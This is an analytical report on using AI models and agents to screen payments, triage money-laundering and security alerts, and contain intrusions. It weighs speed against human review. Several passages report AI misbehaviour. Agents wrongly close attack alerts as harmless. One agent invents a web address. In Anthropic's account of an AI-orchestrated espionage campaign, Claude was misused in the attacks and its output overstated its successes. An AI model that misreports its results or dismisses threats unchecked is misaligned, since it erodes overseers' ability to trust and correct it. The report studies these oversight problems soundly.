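A delay of a second and a half is too long for a card payment but would fit within the time allowed for an instant transfer. Tan and colleagues propose that a fast model screen every payment and a language model score only the ambiguous or high-risk ones. They tested the language-model part by replaying 16,140 real payments from a nine-week period, 813 of them fraudulent. Their best version caught 12.3 percentage points more of the fraud than a decision-tree model trained once at the start, and 8.1 points more than one retrained during the period.

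The language model needed the customer's history to outperform the trees. When it saw only the current payment, it caught 21.6 percentage points less fraud than they did. With the history, it could recognise a new pattern before anyone had labelled examples of it. In a burst of 206 low-value frauds, the full system caught 41.7 points more than the fixed tree model, while retraining the trees gained only 9.2 points.

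This is promising evidence for using a language model to check live payments, but it comes from a replay of one company's private data. The system blocked about 6% of payments and the tree models blocked 5%, though the system still did better when both blocked the same number. The sample included every known fraud but only some of the legitimate payments, so it can't show how many good customers the system would block in normal use. Newer language models also did worse on the same test, so a bank can't assume that upgrading will help.

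Ant International has a transaction foundation model, which learns from payment histories instead of text. The company has used this 7-billion-parameter model to decide live card payments since August 2026. The model only produces a score, so it is not an agent.

Han and colleagues report that the model reduced the overall loss rate by 37.88% compared with the company's regularly retrained decision trees. This is the company's figure for its own product, and it covers a four-month trial in which none of the models intervened for the first eight weeks. The second stage, when each model made real decisions with the same 0.5% budget, is a better guide. In that stage, chargebacks, the payments that card issuers reverse after a dispute, were 28% lower as a share of payment value, or 26% lower after adjusting for payment dates. The reduction was about 18% compared with a neural network the company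 already used.

A rough check supports the smaller figures. In the first stage, the 0.5% of payments that the new model ranked as riskiest contained 29.8% of the fraud, compared with 7.4% for the trees. If the frauds were of average size, letting through 70.2% of them instead of 92.6% would cut losses by 24%. The company stopped counting frauds 11 days after the trial ended, before some victims of the latest ones would have disputed their payments, though this affected all the models.

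Visa was at an earlier stage when it described its own foundation model in *TREASURE* (2025). The paper reports offline results, calls the model fast enough for real-time processing and says Visa was working towards full deployment.

Tan and Han compare one automatic system with another. Their results suggest that banks can gain from better models, but don't show whether taking an analyst out of the decision reduces fraud, because the decision trees already worked without one.

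### Laws that give people time

The claim that speed forces autonomy is weaker for transfers, because legislators chose the speed. European banks used to bundle transfers and submit them at set times. The instant scheme began in 2017, and joining it was optional for seven years, according to the trade publication Payment Expert (2026). Its time limits also used to be looser. The 5-, 7- and 9-second marks replaced marks at 10, 20 and 25 seconds, according to a European Central Bank (ECB) document.

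Even 25 seconds was too short for an analyst to review a payment, so that change did not remove any human reviewers. More importantly, the regulation requires every bank that offers ordinary euro transfers to offer instant ones too, at no higher price. It also allows banks to make instant transfers the default. More payments will therefore move too fast for human review.

UK law gives banks more time. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion* explains that a payment must normally reach the payee's account by the end of the next business day. Banks usually move money much faster than this law requires. Since 30 October 2024, they have also been allowed to delay a transfer for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by somebody other than the payer.

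The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains how banks may delay a payment. If a customer orders a transfer on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds for a delay and until the end of Friday to complete or refuse the payment. It may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the payee's bank, and must release the money as soon as its concerns are resolved. An unusual payment is a reason to ask questions, but it isn't automatically suspicious.

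The delay helps against authorised payment scams because a conversation with the customer can reveal what the fraud score can't, such as that a caller told her to move her savings to a "safe" account. Firms told the FCA that a victim who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by paying through another bank. The FCA confirmed that banks may try to talk the victim out of paying, and says they will probably need staff whom customers can reach in real time, by phone or in a branch.

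Software is still essential because a bank that normally sends money within seconds has to stop a suspicious transfer within seconds too. The fraud score therefore determines which payments the analysts see. But the software can now hold a payment instead of having to send or refuse it. A hold is reversible, at least when the payment isn't urgent.

Delays also hurt people whose payments are legitimate. The bank must cover interest and charges caused by the delay, such as a late fee on a credit card, but not wider losses, such as a missed investment. Some firms worried that when a customer pays a shop directly from a bank account, the shop might assume a delayed payment has been cancelled and keep the goods, then receive the money days later.

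The guidance doesn't estimate how much fraud the delays prevent or how many legitimate payments they hold up, so their benefit is uncertain. The FCA planned to collect data from firms, and expects them to record why they delayed each payment, for how long, and whether it eventually went through. In the previous section's example, holding payments for review stops being worthwhile once delaying a legitimate one costs about £15. A late birthday present might cost less than that, but a late deposit on a house could cost far more.

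Cooling-off periods and transfer limits apply whether or not a payment looks suspicious, so they don't depend on an accurate fraud score. A cooling-off period delays a whole class of payments, such as the first large transfer to a new payee, which affects many more honest customers than holding only suspicious payments. A limit affects only payments above a certain size. Under the EU regulation, customers can ask for a daily or per-transfer maximum, and the bank must refuse an instant transfer that exceeds it.

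That limit protects a customer whose phone has been stolen better than one whom a scammer is coaching. According to the regulation's preamble, customers should be able to raise or remove their limits immediately, so a scammer can talk the victim through doing that too. A waiting period before a higher limit took effect would give the victim time to reconsider, but it would conflict with the preamble. The regulation does let a customer and her bank schedule a transfer for later, and the ten seconds then start at the agreed time. A bank could perhaps use this to offer a voluntary overnight delay on large transfers.

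The payee-name check gives the customer information but no extra time. It can expose a scammer who claims that an account belongs to the tax office, but not one who gives the real account holder's name and a believable story. The customer may also ignore the warning.

None of these measures would let analysts keep up with a thief testing stolen cards. Han and colleagues describe a thief who switched cards after the first refusal, then switched both the card and the device after the second. The third attempt succeeded 120 seconds after the first.

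## More alerts than staff can review

A bank looking for money laundering has much more time than one checking an instant transfer. US banks have 30 days to report suspicious activity after first detecting it, according to *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that receives these reports. The banks' difficulty is the number of alerts. Real cases are so rare that even a good detector mostly raises false alarms, and somebody has to work out which ones are false.

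Suppose a bank handles one million payments a day, of which one in 1,000 is fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 good payments. That produces 900 real alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only 8% of the day's 10,890 alerts are real. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 340 full-time staff.

| Change | Alerts per day | Share that are real | Reviewers needed |
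|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,890 | 8.3% | 340 |
| The detector catches every fraud | 10,990 | 9.1% | 343 |
| It wrongly flags 0.5% of good payments, not 1% | 5,895 | 15.3% | 184 |
| Fraud is ten times rarer | 10,089 | 0.9% | 315 |

The review workload depends almost entirely on how many legitimate payments the detector flags, so the bank would need nearly as many reviewers even if 90% of fraudsters stopped.

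A bank with 100 reviewers could look at only 3,200 of these alerts a day. It could make the detector less sensitive until staff could review every alert, but it would then miss more fraud. Alternatively, it could let software review some of the alerts, as the AI reviewer does in the cost model.

### Alert volumes and costs

The fullest count of money-laundering alerts comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of US banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group. According to American Action Forum's *Anti Money Laundering Regulation*, the banks surveyed reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, which are used to notify the authorities of possible crimes. They employed over 14,000 people on this and related work, at a cost of about $2.4 billion.

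That is one report for every 25 alerts. The other 24 were not necessarily false alarms, because several alerts can lead to one report and a bank may close an alert about a real launderer. Dividing the two totals gives $150 per alert, which overstates the cost because the same staff and budget also covered other duties, such as reporting large cash transactions.

Official figures leave out most of this work. According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020), a law firm's summary, FinCEN estimated that evaluating 5.56 million cases takes about 1.8 million hours, or 20 minutes per case. It assumed that 42% of cases lead to a report, a figure it took from the Bank Policy Institute. A case here is an alert that somebody has already judged worth a closer look. The estimate excludes the earlier step of reviewing the alerts, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN's Suspicious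 Activity Report Renewal Notice Seeks Public Comment*. FinCEN said it lacked the data to estimate the burden of some steps.

Banks and FinCEN still disagree about how much staff time the reports take. FinCEN estimates 1.98 hours per report, while the Bank Policy Institute (2024) estimates 21.41, based on 15 banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The banks' figure divides all the hours relevant staff worked by the number of reports, so it includes time spent on alerts that didn't lead to a report. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million reports, up from 4.3 million in 2022. At 2,000 working hours a year, the lower estimate implies about 4,800 full-time staff across the country and the higher one about 51,000. The higher estimate is probably too high, because the largest banks' hours per report aren't typical, but the lower one leaves out the alert reviews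 that AI agents could take over.

The work is also concentrated in a few firms. Ten firms filed nearly half of the 2.75 million reports in 2019, while 56% of filers sent fewer than ten each. A small lender that files five reports a year has little reason to automate them.

Security teams have a similar problem. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) says that analysts working at scale process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. Many of the rest are what the paper calls benign triggers, where a rule correctly spots a suspicious pattern but the activity is normal for that organisation. An analyst has to know the organisation to tell these from real break-ins. However, *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which security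 staff complained more about managers' fixation on metrics than about false alarms.

### An agent on a money-laundering alert

For the café that deposits far more cash than it could plausibly earn, an agent starts by gathering records, such as the account-opening file, a year of deposits, earlier alerts and any linked accounts. *CyberAId* (2026), a proposed design for financial firms, would also map transfers across e-wallets, bank accounts and cards. The map can reveal structuring, in which a customer splits up deposits to stay below a reporting limit, and layering, in which money passes through several accounts to hide its origin.

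The agent then compares the café with past cases. If investigators have closed similar alerts after finding that a business had expanded, it checks whether the café has too. It finds that the owner took over the shop next door a month before the deposits rose, drafts a finding that cites the lease and the dates, and recommends closing the alert. Without such an explanation, it would recommend escalation and draft a suspicious activity report.

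A person still approves that report. SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN*, a summary of a letter from several trade bodies, lists a second review and "necessary approvals" among the steps before filing. An agent could save time on the writing, since 83% of the reports filed in 2019 had a narrative of one page or less. In *CyberAId*, whether a case goes to a person depends on the system's confidence, the amount of money and the firm's legal duties.

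Gathering the records seems to matter more than the language model's own judgement. In tests reported in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a model that saw only limited details of each alert did worse than older machine-learning methods. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases caught with the share of flags that are right, was 0.41 out of 1. Letting it retrieve evidence raised the score to 0.59, and adding checks on its answers raised it to 0.62. Even the best version caught only 75% of the suspicious alerts, too few for a bank to let it close alerts alone.

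Better detection can reduce the wasted work without giving software any more autonomy. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that finds money mules (people who let criminals move money through their accounts) and writes an explanation for each alert. In its first month in production, with three analysts, it raised 302 alerts, compared with 211 a month under the old rules. The share that proved useful rose from 61% to 89%, which means about 269 useful alerts instead of 129, and 33 wasted ones instead of 82. But one month is a short trial, and the explanations may have led analysts to accept some alerts they would otherwise have dismissed.

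### An agent on a security alert

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe an agent they built while two of them worked as analysts in a university's security team. A typical alert says that a computer on the campus network has contacted a suspicious address. The analyst gives the agent the ticket number, and the agent looks up the address in databases of known threats. It then searches the network logs to find which internal address made the contact, matches that address to a device in a second system, and finds the device's owner in a third. Each search depends on the result of the one before. Analysts previously did all this by copying values between browser tabs.

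The agent then drafts a report with a verdict, a recommendation and screenshots of the evidence. It can read the university's systems but can't change them, so it can't close a ticket or disable an account. The analyst checks the draft, decides what to do and files the final report under her own name.

The agent was weak at comparing alerts with past cases. It repeatedly returned "uncertain" on alerts about a type of internet tunnel that looks suspicious in isolation. The analysts closed 15 of these alerts as harmless because they knew that students often set up such tunnels on their own devices, a fact missing from the agent's databases.

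### Time saved and attacks missed

Early evidence that AI speeds up security work came from Microsoft, which sells such tools. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared companies that had adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot assistant with companies that had not. Three months after adoption, the average time to resolve an incident was 30% lower relative to the comparison group. Bono, Grana and Xu did not claim that the assistant caused the whole difference, since adopters may have changed other things too. Resolution time also doesn't measure whether the decisions were right.

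A later Microsoft experiment addresses both problems. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups and had each analyst judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. The second saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The third saw the emails in the same order but didn't know an agent was involved.

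With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes that people read only the emails the agent calls malicious and that the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case on the 93 emails in the original sample. If instead 20% of emails are malicious and the agent catches 80% of them, with 80% of its warnings correct, the gain falls to 3.1 times. In both cases, 83% of the gain comes from giving the agent autonomy to close the emails it calls harmless without an analyst reading them, and 17% comes from the verdicts and explanations that help analysts decide.

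The effect on accuracy is less clear. Participants caught an average of 70% of malicious emails with the less accurate agent, compared with 79% without AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real decline.

Savings are smaller when people still check everything. Over about three months, six analysts used Banstola and colleagues' agent on 108 tickets. One of the three main users took a median of 7.6 minutes per ticket, compared with their own estimate of 15 minutes by hand. Another took 9.9 minutes, compared with an estimate of 10 to 20. The third took 20.6 minutes, which was within the estimate for a complex ticket but far above the 8 minutes estimated for a routine one. The researchers estimated the overall saving at 30% to 50%. That figure relies on the analysts' memories of how long tickets took by hand, and the analysts chose which tickets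 to give the agent. But the measured times include interruptions, which would make the saving look smaller.

Tsegai and colleagues tested AI agents working without human help on 1,247 alerts from a recording of a four-day attack on a simulated company network. The attack itself caused 225 of the alerts. Five common agent designs closed between 40% and 70% of these attack alerts as harmless.

The agents' main mistake was to treat an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. When their searches found no related activity, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse. On review, one design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

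The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges between them. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This version missed only seven of the attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, so a team using it would have read about 230 alerts instead of 1,247.

The test was easier than it appears from those numbers. Two detection rules had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line instruction to escalate everything from those two rules would have caught slightly more attacks than the redesigned agent, with no false alarms. The researchers also designed that agent after studying failures on the same alerts. Their results are good evidence that ordinary agents close alerts too readily, but weak evidence that the redesigned agent would miss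 only 3% of attacks elsewhere.

### When approval becomes a formality

A firm that doesn't trust an agent to close alerts can require a person to approve each closure. In the bank example, suppose the agent proposes closing all 9,990 false alerts and, by mistake, 27 of the 900 real ones. Checking each proposal for 15 minutes would take 313 people, so the bank would save almost nothing. If the reviewers spent one minute on each, 21 people would be enough, but each of them would approve about 480 closures a day.

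Mistakes would also be too rare to keep reviewers alert. One proposed closure in 371 is wrong, so a reviewer who spends the full 15 minutes on each would come across a mistake about once every 12 working days.

Bono's experiment tested how people behave in this position by attaching a false verdict of "not malicious", with a plausible explanation, to malicious emails. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, while those working without AI missed 17%. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, its verdict had no clear effect, and both groups were about equally likely to call the email malicious.

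Analysts without AI caught more of the planted attacks partly because they were more suspicious of emails in general. They also called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% for analysts who saw the agent's verdicts. The experimenters had told the second group that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct, which was true in the test, so believing them was usually sensible.

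Bono concludes that showing people the emails that the agent calls harmless has little benefit, and Microsoft's product already closes those emails without review. But the analysts who saw the false verdicts still caught 54% of the planted attacks, while a system that closes the same emails without review catches none. Whether the extra catches justify the analysts' time depends on how much damage an attack would do, which the experiment did not measure.

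Banstola and colleagues found some evidence against over-reliance. Their analysts reused at least part of the agent's text in 91% of tickets but kept its verdict in only 67%. They used few of its drafts until it began attaching screenshots from the original databases, which let them verify a claim without repeating the search. One analyst also caught a web address that the agent had invented.

Nearly all of this scepticism was about alarms, however. Analysts often lowered an "uncertain" or "malicious" verdict, but they accepted all 38 of the agent's "benign" ones. Those 38 may all have been correct, but nobody independently rechecked them, so the study can't show whether analysts would notice if the agent wrongly dismissed an attack. The analysts were also experienced and knew they were using an unofficial system at their own risk. Staff may be less careful with a tool their managers have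 approved.

Trust tends to grow with use. In a simulation described in *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), analysts began by verifying every suggestion and later intervened only when they thought it necessary. The paper treats this as a sensible response to an accurate assistant. It may be, but a few weeks without a visible mistake are weak evidence against an error that occurs once in 371 closures.

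Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 security staff at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents, though they valued them for writing reports. As they delegated more, their concern moved from false alarms to attacks that nobody would notice. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 60% of traditional financial institutions named loss of human oversight as a risk, compared with 42% of regulators.

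A bank could review a random sample of closures, as it can with payments that its fraud model allows. In the example, a 5% sample would take 16 people and include one or two mistakes a day. Judging by the group without AI in Bono's experiment, hiding the agent's verdict from these reviewers should also help, though it would also lead to more false alarms. *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that delaying a recommendation can make people, particularly experienced analysts, rely on AI too little, and instead presents evidence for and against each explanation without choosing one.

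Managers could also rotate staff between tasks or plant known attacks in the queue. If one in every 50 closures were a planted case, a reviewer who handles 480 a day would see nine or ten, and her manager could count how many she missed. But Bono's planted errors measured attention during a single session, and none of these studies tests whether planted cases, sampling or rotation keep people attentive over months.

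### Why closing an alert is a decision

Closing an alert is often the last decision anyone makes about the matter, though it looks like doing nothing because no customer loses an account and no computer goes offline. If an agent wrongly escalates the café, an investigator spends 15 minutes finding out about the shop next door. But if the café is laundering money and the agent closes the alert, the laundering continues, and the bank may learn of it only from another alert or a call from the police.

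*CORTEX* (2025) uses the well-known data breach at the retailer Target to illustrate the danger of too much noise. Target's security tools had raised alerts about the attack, but staff failed to act on them, so the alerts did not protect the company.

When a bank closes a money-laundering alert, investigators also lose information whose value the bank cannot judge. Reports go into a database that 464 US agencies can search, so a modest suspicion about the café may become important when another bank reports its supplier. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the investigations opened by the US tax authority's criminal division began with a filing by a bank or other business, usually a suspicious activity report, and 88.6% had at least one such filing about the main suspect. These figures come from FinCEN, which has an interest in showing that the reports are useful, and they don't show how many of the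 4.8 million reports anyone reads.

The rules still require less of banks when they close an alert than when they file a report. US regulators confirmed in October 2025 that banks need not document a decision not to file, as summarised in the FDIC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). That saves staff time, but a bank that kept no record could not later check which alerts its agent was wrong to close. An agent can log its searches and reasons with almost no extra work, so banks have little excuse for not keeping those records.

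Banks have a reason to keep their detectors sensitive. Each year from fiscal 2015 to 2018, US regulators cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for breaking anti-money-laundering rules, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. But a sensitive detector produces more alerts, which strengthens the case for letting an agent close them. Tsegai and colleagues found that four of their five original designs retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though wrong closures were harder to discover than wrong escalations.

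## Attacks that move faster than security teams

A security alert becomes less useful the longer it waits in the queue, because an intruder who controls one computer usually tries to reach others. If the security team disconnects a payroll clerk's laptop before that happens, it has one machine to clean, but if it acts later, it has to work out which other machines and accounts the intruder has used, and it may have to shut down services that customers need. Security firms use the term "breakout time" for the time between an intruder's first access and their move to a second system.

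In a second, slower race, attackers try to exploit software flaws before staff can repair them. AI is speeding up attackers in both races, and security companies and some regulators conclude that defenders need automation to keep up. The case for automation is much stronger for disconnecting a laptop than for changing a bank's live systems.

### How fast intruders spread

The best-known figures come from CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software. It reports that criminals took 29 minutes on average to break out in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. The average was 79 minutes in 2022 and 62 minutes in 2023, according to Security Magazine's *Average breakout time for intrusive activity is 62 minutes* (2024), and the 2026 announcement implies about 48 minutes in 2024.

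Part of this fall could come from the way CrowdStrike measures it. CrowdStrike explained in *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) that it averaged only intrusions in which it had detected a move to another system and knew which kind of group was responsible. The average therefore leaves out attackers whom defenders stop on the first machine. Slow attackers are the easiest to stop in time, so faster defence removes more of them from the sample, which lowers the average even if attackers are no faster.

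The effect could be large. CrowdStrike (2022) reported an average breakout time of 84 minutes for the year to June 2022 and said that 30% of criminal intrusions broke out in under 30 minutes. Both numbers fit an exponential distribution, in which an attacker who has not yet broken out is equally likely to do so in any given minute. If defenders had stopped every intrusion that had not broken out within an hour, the average for the rest would have been about 26 minutes, even though no attacker had sped up. Defenders were far less effective than that, so attackers probably did get faster, but by an unknown amount.

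CrowdStrike also gains from alarming numbers. Its 2019 article ends by recommending the company's products, and its director of product marketing has promoted breakout time as [the measure of how quickly security teams must respond]. The 27-second record is particularly useful to a seller because no analyst could react in that time, but it comes from a single intrusion.

Two other security companies, which also sell defences, report similar or slower times. ReliaQuest's *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* (2026) reports that intruders took an average of 34 minutes to move to another machine in 2025, and four minutes in the fastest case. Sophos (2026) found that intruders needed 3.4 hours to reach the Active Directory server, which controls accounts and permissions at many large firms. The two findings are compatible because reaching that server is usually a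 later step than the first move to another machine.

Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then hand the access to a second group, which might encrypt the victim's files for ransom. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). Google Cloud (2026) says this makes triage at human speed obsolete.

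That conclusion goes too far. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved such a hand-off. The 22 seconds also measure how quickly one group hands access to another, not how quickly the attack spreads. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in, so the hand-off can be almost immediate even if the second group does nothing for hours.

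In Mandiant's cases, intruders had been in the network for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. In spying cases the median was 122 days. Sophos found a median of three days across its own cases. Even that is far longer than alerts wait in any queue, so many firms would gain more from noticing intruders sooner than from reacting faster after noticing them.

### Automatic containment, step by step

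Microsoft's Defender security software includes one of the more fully documented systems for automatic containment. According to Microsoft, the system works in stages, first combining signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud services into a single incident. A strange program on a clerk's laptop or an odd login might be harmless alone, but the two together within a few minutes are much more suspicious.

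Next, the software identifies which devices and accounts the attacker is using. If its confidence is high enough, it acts. It can isolate a laptop by cutting nearly all its network connections while keeping those the security service needs, or it can disable the clerk's account. It can also leave the account enabled and only block its use on protected machines, which stops some attacks with less disruption.

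An analyst then investigates and can reverse the action. Isolation also has a time limit, so a laptop doesn't stay disconnected if everyone forgets about it.

The system uses several kinds of machine learning, including decision trees and small language models. But it is closer to a card-fraud model than to an AI agent, because it chooses from a short list of actions that its designers fixed in advance.

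Microsoft describes a case at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team, in which a user opened a malicious file. The software isolated the user's laptop 128 seconds after the first serious alert, taking 102 seconds to decide on isolation, 14 to start it and 12 to complete it. An analyst who later picked up the case found the laptop already disconnected.

The 128 seconds begin with the alert, not with the attacker's first access. According to Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the file between 8:30 and 9:22, and the alert came just after 9:23. That would have given the attacker between three and 55 minutes before isolation, although another part of the same page puts the opening at the time of the alert. The example, which Microsoft chose, shows that automatic isolation can be quick, but not that it prevented a wider attack, because Microsoft saw no attempt to spread to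 other machines.

### A 29-minute breakout and a 60-minute queue

A team with a 60-minute queue would be 31 minutes late for an attacker who took 29 minutes, but some attackers are slow enough to catch. The table shows the share of attacks that a team would contain before they spread, assuming that attackers take 29 minutes on average and that their times follow the same exponential pattern that fitted the 2022 figures.

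| Time from alert to containment | If the alert comes at once | If the alert comes after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 128 seconds | 93% | 55% |
| 10 minutes | 71% | 42% |
| 30 minutes | 36% | 21% |
| 60 minutes | 13% | 8% |

A 60-minute queue is therefore too slow for most attacks. CrowdStrike used to advise firms to follow a "1-10-60 rule": detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within ten and deal with it within an hour. That was reasonable when the average breakout took nearly two hours, but it would also be too slow now.

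The case for automatic containment holds even if the true average is still 84 minutes rather than 29. A team that takes an hour would then contain about 49% of attacks in time, while software that takes 128 seconds would contain 97%. But a 15-minute delay in detection would reduce the software's share more than the team's, so a firm that buys rapid containment but neglects detection will lose much of the benefit.

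ReliaQuest claims that AI and automation can contain threats within four minutes, compared with up to 16 hours by hand. This compares a good result for software with the worst result for people. A fairer comparison would use typical times for both, on the same kinds of alert.

A well-staffed team could shorten its queue by putting likely intrusions first, but it would still need people working when attacks happen. Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware, the software that encrypts a victim's files for ransom, outside business hours. Isolating an innocent employee's laptop also does the least harm during those hours, because the employee is probably asleep. A firm could sensibly let its software isolate laptops without approval at night and require approval during the day.

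### Wrong isolations and exempt machines

Microsoft says its containment actions are right at least 99% of the time. It tests each new detector in audit mode, where the software only records what it would have done, and then releases the detector gradually. Microsoft uses its own software and experts to determine which cases count as real attacks. The 99% figure covers only cases where the system acted, so a system could reach it by acting on a handful of obvious attacks and missing all the others.

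Under the cost model, this error rate is acceptable for a laptop but perhaps not for a server. Suppose the software is 99% sure of an attack, and waiting an hour for an analyst would cost £50,000 on average in further damage if the attack is real. Waiting would then cost an average of about £49,500, plus the analyst's time. Isolating the machine immediately would cost an average of 1% of the cost of a wrong isolation. Waiting for approval is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong isolation would cost about £5 million or more. Isolating a clerk's laptop would not cost that much, but a bank might lose that sum if software disconnected its payment system on a busy afternoon.

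A Microsoft manager quoted in TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365* made the same point, saying that the software significantly disrupts the business if it isolates machines because of ransomware that turns out not to exist. At that stage, Microsoft did not let the feature act on key systems at all.

According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, which quotes Microsoft's documentation, full automatic isolation now applies only to ordinary workstations. On a domain controller, the server that checks employees' logins, Defender can instead block particular kinds of connection and leave the rest working. This is a sensible compromise, but it limits Defender most on the machines that intruders most want to reach.

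Customers can also exempt named accounts, network addresses or groups of devices from automated responses, as Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains. For a group of devices, they can choose to require approval before the software makes some or all repairs. Microsoft advises against exemptions because they weaken protection, and an intruder who takes over an exempt account can indeed keep using it until a person steps in. But Microsoft doesn't bear the cost when its software disconnects a customer's payment server.

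An average error rate also doesn't show whether many errors will happen at once. If each of 1,000 isolations has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about ten employees wrongly lose their connections on different days, but if one faulty detector causes all ten errors, they may happen in the same minute and in the same department. A firm can guard against this by capping how many machines the software may isolate in an hour without human approval. The cap would slow the response to a real attack on hundreds of machines, so someone who can lift it has to be reachable at night.

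### AI as a reason to hurry

Security teams were already automating containment before attackers had capable language models, and AI-driven attacks have since given them another reason to do so. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including financial institutions. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, at a pace no human team could match.

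People still chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. The model's output also overstated its successes, for example by listing login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results, as analysts do with their own agents. Anthropic also sells AI to defenders and published few details that outsiders could check, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

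The models have improved since then. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the newest models had exceeded the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. Using another research group's measurements, it found that the length of software task that models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months, a rate that would increase it about sevenfold in a year. These results suggest that last year's attacks are a poor guide to next year's, though they don't show that a model could succeed against a bank with alert staff.

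AI seems to have caused little of the damage so far. Kutscher says that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. Banks are automating largely because of attacks they expect.

Financial authorities became much more concerned in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The International Monetary Fund warned that such tools could let attackers target weaknesses in widely used systems simultaneously (Das and Panda, *Banking sector buckles up to tackle rising cybersecurity risks from Mythos*, 2026). Canada's bank regulator told the largest institutions that they would have less time to find and fix flaws (The News International, *Canadian regulator warns banks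 of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, 2026).

In a May statement, the UK's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told firms to repair flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers. They recommended automation "where appropriate" and told firms to limit the operational risks of moving faster. They also asked firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that work at a speed comparable to AI-driven attacks. The statement added no new rules, and the authorities did not tell firms to remove human approval.

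The largest banks in the euro area, which the ECB supervises, had no access to Mythos in May. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, said in an interview that this was no excuse for inaction, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). In July, the chair of the ECB's supervisory board warned bank chief executives in a letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), that AI was shortening the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it.

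Banks have to send the ECB their action plans by 31 October 2026, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026). The ECB also postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 to free up the banks' time, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). This small concession suggests that the ECB sees staff time as one limit on how fast banks can act. US regulators had set no formal expectations by late May, according to Pape's *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (2026).

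### Flaws arrive faster than repairs

When someone finds a flaw in a program, the supplier publishes a patch, and each bank that uses the program has to install it. Attackers can also study what the patch changes to learn where the flaw was. AI speeds up both finding flaws and studying patches, so attackers can be ready sooner, while a bank's own procedures take as long as before.

Firms were already falling behind on patching software flaws. The 2026 edition of a yearly study of data breaches by the US telecoms company Verizon found that attackers got in by exploiting such flaws in 31% of cases, more than by any other route, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren't Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). SecurityWeek (2026) reports from the same study that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Firms fixed only 26% of the flaws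 that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier.

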